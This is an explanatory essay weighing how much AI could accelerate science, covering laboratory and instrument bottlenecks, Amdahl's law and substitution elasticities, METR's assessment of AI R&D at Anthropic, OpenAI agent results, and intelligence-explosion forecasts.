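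The result may also have less to do with laboratories than it seems. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that only about a quarter of the scientists named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint, rising to nearly a third in the physical sciences and engineering. Many of the others may be slowed by checking. Among those who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saved time verifying its output. The study's headline saving of nearly seven hours a week is also an average over only the scientists who reported a net saving (Campus Technology, *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs*, 2026), so the average over all users is presumably lower.

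A longer backlog of untested hypotheses could contain many discoveries or very few. Mihai Codreanu told Gamble that the study didn't measure the hypotheses' quality, though he suspects many are worth considering. If most are poor, the problem is choosing the good ones to test, and that takes thinking.

AI is not yet very good at choosing among scientific ideas. In an experiment described in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had generated from the scientists' own papers. Other models that judged the same ideas agreed only weakly with the scientists. A model trained on the scientists' ratings did up to 27% better. But the scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own, so a model that copies their taste may overlook the same things they do. Finding out which ideas are true requires testing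 a sample of them.

### What automated laboratories can do

Autonomous laboratories might clear the backlog. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, robots mix powders, bake them in ovens and examine the products with X-rays, and an AI chooses the next recipe. Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that the lab runs experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher.

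The robots still need people. If a rack jams or a sample spills, everything stops until a student logs in and tries to fix it. In 2023 the A-Lab's scientists reported in *Nature* that it had made dozens of new materials within days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the measurements supported the claims, and the journal later published a correction. The robots had run the experiments quickly, but researchers disagreed about how to interpret the results.

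Automation works best when every experiment has the same few steps. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories are mostly limited to some kinds of chemistry, and that experiments on animals are much harder to automate. Automated laboratories can also be extremely expensive. A hundredfold gain at the A-Lab therefore doesn't imply a similar gain for a laboratory that studies ageing mice.

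Some biologists hope to replace part of the laboratory with "virtual cells", AI models that predict how a cell will respond to a drug or a genetic change. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* calls them a new frontier and lists several major releases in 2025. That year, Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze and his colleagues tested how well several models predict what happens when scientists switch genes on or off, but none beat simple linear formulas.

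### Three diagnoses of biology

Ruxandra Teslo, Alex Plesa and Amodei all want AI to speed up medicine, but each names a different obstacle.

Teslo (2026), in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, blames clinical trials and the rules that govern them. Trials take about seven years and cost more than a billion dollars per drug. Teslo cites "baby KJ", an infant whom doctors saved with a gene-editing treatment made just for him, as evidence that science is not the constraint. Scientists know how to do the same for other children but can't easily afford to, partly because regulation makes manufacturing more expensive. Teslo also credits faster trials for much of the growth in Chinese companies' share of large Western drug companies' licensing deals, from none a decade ago to more than half now. But China's spending on science also grew rapidly over that period, so it is hard to tell how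 much faster trials contributed.

Eroom's law supports Teslo less clearly. Regulation could explain why each drug costs more even as scientific tools improve, but so could poor predictive validity. Teslo mentions that the decline in productivity has eased in the past decade, partly because genetic evidence has helped companies choose better targets, which is an improvement in thinking and data. Another reason was a shift towards diseases for which approval is easier.

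Plesa (2026) argues in *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data* that progress in biology is limited by instruments. Biologists can make three or four proteins glow and watch them in a living cell, or they can measure about 20,000 variables by killing the cell. No instrument can measure that many variables quickly without harming the cell. For example, if half the cells in every dead sample have a certain gene switched on, half of the cells may keep it on permanently, or all of them may keep switching it on and off. Biologists would have to watch living cells to find out which.

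Plesa's model for the future is the voltage clamp, a device that measures the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane and continuously adjusts the current to hold it steady. It let Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley work out equations in 1952 that still predict nerve impulses. But the clamp controls only one of the thousands of variables in a cell. Medicine can advance without complete control of them. Researchers identified rentosertib's target largely from samples of patients' tissue, and if the drug succeeds in Phase 3, they will have found an effective treatment without tracking the thousands of variables in a living lung cell.

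Amodei thinks the main shortage is of people who can invent new methods. He notes that a few researchers make most of the major discoveries in biology, often several each, which suggests skill more than luck. Many of the projects behind these discoveries were also small and cheap, and most did not depend on one another, so more inventors could work in parallel. However, a successful scientist also attracts money and good students, which would concentrate discoveries among a few researchers even if skill mattered less.

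On Amodei's view, Plesa's instrument is missing because of a shortage of ingenuity. The voltage clamp partly supports this view, since its inventors had to think of using feedback. But they also needed good electronic amplifiers and a suitable animal. They used squid, which have a nerve fibre up to a millimetre thick, wide enough for researchers to push a wire along the inside.

The three obstacles affect different things. Suppose companies begin trials of 100 drugs a year and 8 eventually succeed. Cutting the length of trials from seven years to three and a half, as Teslo would like, would bring each successful drug to patients three and a half years sooner. There would still be only 8 a year, though, unless cheaper trials led companies to start more. Better instruments or methods that doubled the success rate would give 16 a year, but patients would wait just as long for each one. Faster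 trials could also help raise the success rate, because companies would learn sooner which laboratory tests had predicted the results in patients.

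## How much faster could science go with far greater intelligence?

Most estimates of how much AI could speed up science use one of two formulas. Both separate the work that more intelligence can speed up from the work that it can't, but they differ in how much having more of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

### When part of the work stays slow

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it goes faster:

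speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s),

where p is the share of the original time that the faster part took, and s is how many times faster that part now goes.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* applied this law by treating insight as the 10% that stays slow. The speedup is also limited to tenfold in the opposite case, where thinking takes 90% of a project's time and experiments take 10%. If thinking becomes 100 times faster, that project goes 1/(0.1 + 0.009), or about 9.2, times faster, which is close to the limit.

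Few laboratory projects are 90% thinking. In the eight biomedical projects that Hebenstreit and colleagues studied, the share was 73%, which limits the speed-up from faster thinking alone to 1/0.27, or about 3.7 times. For a tenfold speed-up, everything else would also have to go 2.7 times faster. When the share of thinking is large, small differences in it change the limit a lot. The limit is 20 times if the share is 95% and 100 times if it is 99%, so two people who agree that a field is nearly all thinking can still disagree fivefold about how much AI could speed it up.

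Amdahl's law describes how long one project takes, not how many projects a field can run at once. If projects finished 3.7 times sooner and researchers also ran ten times as many at once, the field would complete 37 times as many each year. But it would also need 37 times as much laboratory work each year, which would require building more laboratories. The law also doesn't account for experiments that better thinking would make unnecessary, and neither does the formula that Hebenstreit and colleagues used.

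### A ceiling that depends on one number

Economists more often use the constant-elasticity production function. Applied to research, it gives the pace of progress, Y, as

Y = [αL^ρ + (1 − α)K^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where L is the amount of thinking, K is the amount of experimental equipment, and both are 1 today. The weight α describes how much thinking matters at the start, and the exponent ρ (rho) describes how well one input can replace the other.

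If ρ is 1, each input can replace the other freely. If ρ is 0, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, L^α × K^(1 − α), and more thinking always helps, though each increase helps less than the last. If ρ is negative, the inputs are complementary. As L grows, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and Y approaches a ceiling of (1 − α)^(1/ρ). The table shows how many times faster progress would go if thinking and equipment had equal weights and only thinking increased.

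| ρ | 10 times the thinking | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no ceiling |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

When ρ is −1, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law, with α in place of p. Anyone who applies Amdahl's law to science therefore assumes that ρ is −1, perhaps without realising it. For a project that is 90% thinking, this gives the tenfold limit. If ρ were −0.5 and α stayed the same, the limit would be a hundredfold.

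The value of ρ matters fairly little for a tenfold increase in thinking but much more for an unlimited one. Forecasts about far greater intelligence depend on the unlimited case, and nobody has measured ρ well for science. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, reports that economists' estimates of ρ for the wider economy run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100. Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, used an estimate for American manufacturing, equivalent to a ρ of −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6, but said it knew of no good estimate for AI research.

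Estimates from factories may be a poor guide to laboratories. Davidson points out that in the data behind them, the ratio of labour to equipment often varies only about twofold, whereas forecasters want to know what happens when thinking increases a thousandfold or more. The estimates also describe the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Greater intelligence can't do much about a shortage of presses in a washing-machine factory, but it may help researchers find a smaller experiment that answers the same question.

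In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used ten years of data on four companies to try to estimate how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other in AI research. In one version of their model they could do so easily, so there was no ceiling on how much adding researchers alone could speed up the work. In another version, which took into account that experiments have to grow along with the largest models, adding researchers was of limited use without more computing power. The data were not enough to determine which version was right.

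ρ may also change over time. Davidson cites a hypothesis by the economist Charles Jones about why inputs seem easier to replace over decades than over a single year. If a factory suddenly gets twice as many workers, they get in one another's way, but its managers eventually reorganise the work to make use of them. In Jones's model, ρ is 0 in the long run. If research works similarly, the ceiling is temporary. AI companies might reorganise their software research within weeks, while a hospital or an accelerator laboratory would take years.

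Even with the right ρ, forecasters would have to know which input is scarcer today. At a ρ of −0.5, the ceiling is 25 if a field mainly lacks thinking (α = 0.8), but only 1.6 if it mainly lacks equipment (α = 0.2). A reader who commented on Davidson's post imagined a world with today's computers but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than usual. Somebody in that world who assumed that a little more thinking and a little more equipment would help equally could use the same formula to conclude that billions of superintelligent researchers would make progress only a few times faster than Bob does. Real companies are already far faster than Bob, so that assumption must be wrong for his world.

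More laboratories and instruments would also raise the ceiling. With ten times as much equipment, a ceiling of 4 becomes 40. A tenfold increase would take about 17 years if equipment doubled every five years, and a little over three years if it doubled every year. AI could help by designing instruments and running robots, though some experiments would still have to wait for the results of others.

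### AI research as a test case

The best evidence on these questions comes from AI research, because its experiments run on computers. Researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow, and the supply of computing power triples each year, according to Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Few laboratory sciences can expand their equipment that fast, so a shortage of experiments should hold back AI research less than most fields.

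Some people still expect compute to prevent an intelligence explosion. They argue that researchers can't predict which training methods will succeed, so they have to try them, and every trial uses compute. As the easy improvements run out, each new one takes more trials. Once AI has made the best possible use of the available computers, progress would slow however many automated researchers a company had.

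Davidson replies that researchers need experiments rather than compute itself, and that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same computers can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. A sceptic might answer that researchers learn mainly from experiments nearly as large as the biggest models. But Davidson points out that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed over the past decade, even though the world can now run fewer experiments of that size because the largest models have grown faster than the total supply of compute. This counts against the strictest version of the sceptic's argument but doesn't refute a milder one, since the number of AI researchers grew over the same period and may have offset the fall in large experiments.

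Davidson thinks ρ for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10–40% chance that, within a year and without new hardware, AI could improve its own software enough to match the effect of 100,000 times more training compute. He calls these numbers very tentative. One of his reasons for optimism is a survey of only eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI would progress six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

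In 2026, AI companies began to publish better evidence, in the form of figures about their own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Kwa estimated how much more research this represents. If researchers used to spend half their time writing code, and AI helps with nothing else, the Cobb–Douglas function gives 8^0.5, or 2.8 times as much.

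Kwa also noticed that the eightfold increase in code is evidence about how well one kind of work can replace another. If every piece of code required a fixed amount of planning and discussion, researchers could use at most twice as much code as before (1/(1 − 0.5)), and would have no reason to write eight times as much. This assumes they write only useful code. Kwa acknowledges that AI's code may be wordier, and that people now ask for programs they would never have bothered to write by hand. He roughly estimates that each person produces 2.5 times as much research. The calculation doesn't cover the more important question of whether thinking can replace compute.

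### What METR found at Anthropic

For eleven weeks between August and October 2026, a small team from METR studied Anthropic's research from inside the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on tasks with clear instructions and answers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on an index combining many tests of ability, Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

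METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

The size of the acceleration is much less certain than its existence. Other reasonable ways of analysing the index give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that this included the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the part of the assessment that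 matters most for the dispute over compute. The result surprised some well-informed forecasters, including Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the researchers themselves must be working far more than twice as fast as before. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Models improve both because companies train them with more compute and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to account for half of the improvement. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of improvement, because (1 + 3)/2 = 2.

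Finding better methods takes both researchers and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and ρ is 0, tripling the pace of discovery takes 3², or nine, times as much research labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times to allow for uncertainty, then raises it to perhaps ten because researchers find the easier ideas first. She compares this to ten days passing inside the company for every day outside. Hiring ten times as many people would not have the same effect, because a large team has to divide the work and coordinate.

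Cotra assumed that ρ is 0 to calculate her tenfold figure, so the figure isn't evidence for that value. But if better methods really were discovered three times as fast, with equal weights and no extra compute for experiments, ρ couldn't be −1, because at that value extra research labour could at most double the speed. A threefold speedup would require about 42 times as much research labour if ρ were −0.5, and about 12 times as much if it were −0.2. According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff informally report that AI multiplies their own work about 12-fold, which fits the higher values of ρ better.

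People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up, though. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Respondents to a later survey (METR, 2026) typically thought AI had made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The calculation also depends on how much Anthropic's work has really accelerated. If the true figure is 1.4 times, methods need only have improved 1.8 times as fast, and even a ρ of −1 remains possible.

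### What OpenAI's agents can do alone

OpenAI has measured something narrower, how often AI agents finish a research task without help. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Performance varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring a model's training but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

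Amdahl's law gives a rough limit on the speed-up these figures could imply. If the tasks that agents can finish made up 23% of researchers' work and took the agents no time, research could go at most 1/0.77, or 1.3, times faster. The limit rises to 1.9 at 46%, and to 12.5 if the share doubles again to 92%. Modest speed-ups today could therefore be followed by very large ones, but only if agents can also take over the last tasks, which are probably the hardest. The true share is likely lower than 46%, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and many projects take much longer than four hours.

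OpenAI had been cautious about such measurements in a September report also called *Research acceleration* (2026). It wrote that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with the growth in code and experiments, because research has many potential bottlenecks. People still set research priorities and judged which results to pursue. OpenAI nevertheless aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

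### An explosion in AI research

The most aggressive forecasts assume that AI will soon take over the remaining research tasks and then improve itself. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel's main premise is that AI research resembles the parts of mathematics where AI has done well, because a computer can quickly check whether an idea works. For example, researchers can measure how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Unlike mathematicians, they don't need to understand why a method works to benefit from it.

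Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objected that deciding what to measure is most of the work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answered that real improvements tend to show up on many measures at once. For example, researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at many other things. His answer is reasonable for past breakthroughs, but it relies on people having noticed which improvements were general.

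Patel also described a study he did with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, on how the early stage of training had improved since 2019. They found that better data explained more of the progress than better model designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers filtered existing text better and found better ways to generate artificial text, so these improvements came largely from thinking.

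Patel imagines AI progressing as much in one year as it did from OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 to GPT-6 in 2026, which is roughly a sixfold speed-up. If all of the speed-up had to come from better methods, with compute fixed and thinking and compute weighted equally, it would take 36 times as much thinking at ρ = 0 and about 100 times as much at ρ = −0.2. At ρ = −0.5, no amount of thinking would be enough.

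Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the faster forecasts mainly about how much AI could achieve with fixed compute. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a discussion that Patel hosted, Erdil put the chance of a software-only explosion over the next three years at 10–20%. In such an explosion, AI would make perhaps ten years of progress in six months by using a fixed supply of compute and a roughly fixed supply of real data much more efficiently. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI scenarios, thought an explosion before 2029 more than 50% likely. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

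The two agreed that their probabilities weren't very far apart. METR's results don't show which of them is right, because Anthropic's supply of compute was growing throughout the assessment. To test Erdil's view, a company would have to hold its compute steady while its AI kept improving, and no leading company has a reason to do that.

### A century of science in a decade

An explosion in AI research would supply other sciences with far more thinking, but not directly with more laboratories. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Their main premise is that human research effort grows by roughly 4% a year, while AI's capacity for research is, by their estimate, growing about 25-fold a year. So once AI contributes as much research as people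 do, total research effort would grow extremely fast.

If research effort grows by 4% a year, the next century of research will take about 1,240 times this year's effort. To do all that thinking in ten years, AI would have to supply about 124 times this year's effort every year. If AI's research effort grew 25-fold a year, it would reach that level about 18 months after matching the total effort of human researchers.

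This calculation treats research effort as if it were all thinking. If thinking and equipment instead had equal weights, ρ were −0.5, and equipment stayed at its present level, multiplying thinking by 124 would increase effective research effort only 3.4 times, and the decade would produce roughly 22 years of ordinary progress. With ten times as many laboratories and instruments, it would produce roughly 60 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments and construction will slow progress, but they also expect AI and robots to expand industry, and their forecast depends on that expansion as well as on having many more minds.

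Amodei forecasts about as fast a speedup, with 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, but for a different reason. He guesses that major discoveries could come ten times as often. His forecast doesn't depend on AI rapidly improving itself, because he expects diminishing returns there too.

Amodei says he chose tenfold rather than a hundredfold because experiments have an unavoidable delay and researchers have to repeat them a certain number of times. If a treatment needs five rounds of testing that each last a year, greater intelligence can't finish it in one year, but laboratories could develop a thousand such treatments in parallel in five. He is therefore open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical about a hundred years of progress in one.

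Amodei's forecast therefore depends on most of the important discoveries being independent of one another and on each round being short. He thinks a drug that worked very well could get through development in about a year. But the drug rentosertib is expected to take ten or eleven years, which is longer than the whole period he has in mind, so at that pace there would be no time for a second attempt that learned from the first. His estimate also draws on cases such as CRISPR, where a shortage of ideas caused less of the delay than he supposed.

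### Weak links

Economists who study growth mostly expect much smaller effects. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) would consider it transformational if AI doubled long-run economic growth from 2% to 4% a year. At 4%, an economy grows as much in ten years as it would in about twenty at 2%. Amodei forecasts an acceleration five times as large for biology, although he is predicting discoveries rather than economic output.

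Their model divides research into generating questions, generating ideas, designing solutions and testing them. It multiplies the productivity of the four stages, so a tenfold improvement in one would make science ten times as productive if the others stayed the same. The formula therefore puts no limit on the speedup. The moderate forecast comes from other assumptions, above all that AI will still lack good human judgement for the next ten years or so, especially where data are sparse. Amodei assumes the opposite when he defines powerful AI as able to do everything a biologist does.

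Their formula also doesn't account for ideas tending to get harder to find. In their model, a single lasting improvement in scientific productivity raises the growth rate permanently. If each discovery takes more effort than the last, as Bloom and colleagues found, growth would speed up for a while and then slow again unless AI kept improving.

In 2024 Charles Jones asked how much risk people should accept if AI raised economic growth to, for example, 10% a year. In more recent work, which Agrawal and colleagues summarise, he emphasises "weak links", tasks that hold back the whole because nothing else can replace them. He estimates that even if machines did an unlimited amount of all the cognitive work in the economy, output would rise by only 50%. Cognitive work accounts for about a third of GDP, so Amdahl's law gives the same answer, since 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5.

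The same formula gives a higher limit for science, such as 3.7 times for biomedical projects, because thinking makes up more of the work. But faster science might not make people richer at the same rate, because even if AI discovered better materials and medicines, workers would still have to build factories and nurse patients.

Jones and Christopher Tonetti also modelled a more gradual process, in which machines take over one task after another. Growth eventually accelerates, but output is only 4% above its previous path after 20 years and 19% after 40, because the tasks that people still do improve slowly and limit everything else. Kokotajlo expects AI to automate AI research completely within a few years, so he thinks this long period of partial automation would hardly happen. If some slow tasks remain for decades, as Jones and Tonetti assume, even extremely capable AI would take a long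 time to change the economy.

The economist Daron Acemoglu's forecast is even lower, an increase in GDP of at most 0.9% over ten years. He leaves out any effect of AI on the process of science because he thinks large advances of that kind are unlikely within a decade. So his figure is not an estimate of what abundant scientific thinking would achieve.

### Institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree with the optimists that AI could transform society, but they expect the speed of that change to depend on people and organisations. They think AI's abilities could improve very quickly while hospitals, companies and governments take much longer to change how they work. They cite Amodei's compressed century as an example of the opposing view, that superintelligence will simply remove the obstacles between a new capability and its effects.

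Part of this disagreement is about what counts as progress. If an AI identifies the cause of a disease in 2028 and doctors begin to treat it in 2040, a biologist might date the advance to 2028, while a patient would say 2040. But institutions also affect discovery itself, since scientists need money, permission and volunteers to run a trial.

Amodei thinks medicine will suffer less from slow adoption than other fields. He acknowledges that drug development is too cumbersome, but argues that doctors and patients generally use drugs once they are approved. Even if he is right, approval would still take years, and how many depends on regulators as well as biology. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan don't estimate how much institutions will slow progress, but they have founded a research organisation, STABL, to gather evidence on what limits AI's effects.
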